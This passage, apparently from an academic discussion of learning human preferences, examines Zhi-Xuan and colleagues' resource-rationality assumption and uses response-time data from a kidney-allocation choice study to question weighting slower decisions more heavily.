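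Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality as the missing assumption. It holds that people make good use of limited time and attention, so their mistakes are the ones a sensible person would make to save effort. This rules out the perverse chooser and explains many familiar biases. It is less useful for separating mistakes from changing tastes, because both saving effort and passing tastes can lead to the softmax rule.

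Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a learner should give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought. But in the kidney study, the median time on each controversial pair was 8 seconds when participants departed from their usual choice and 6 seconds when they kept to it. Part of this difference may arise because people who found a pair difficult were both slower and less consistent. Even so, simply weighting slower answers more heavily would give extra weight to the answers that people usually contradict.
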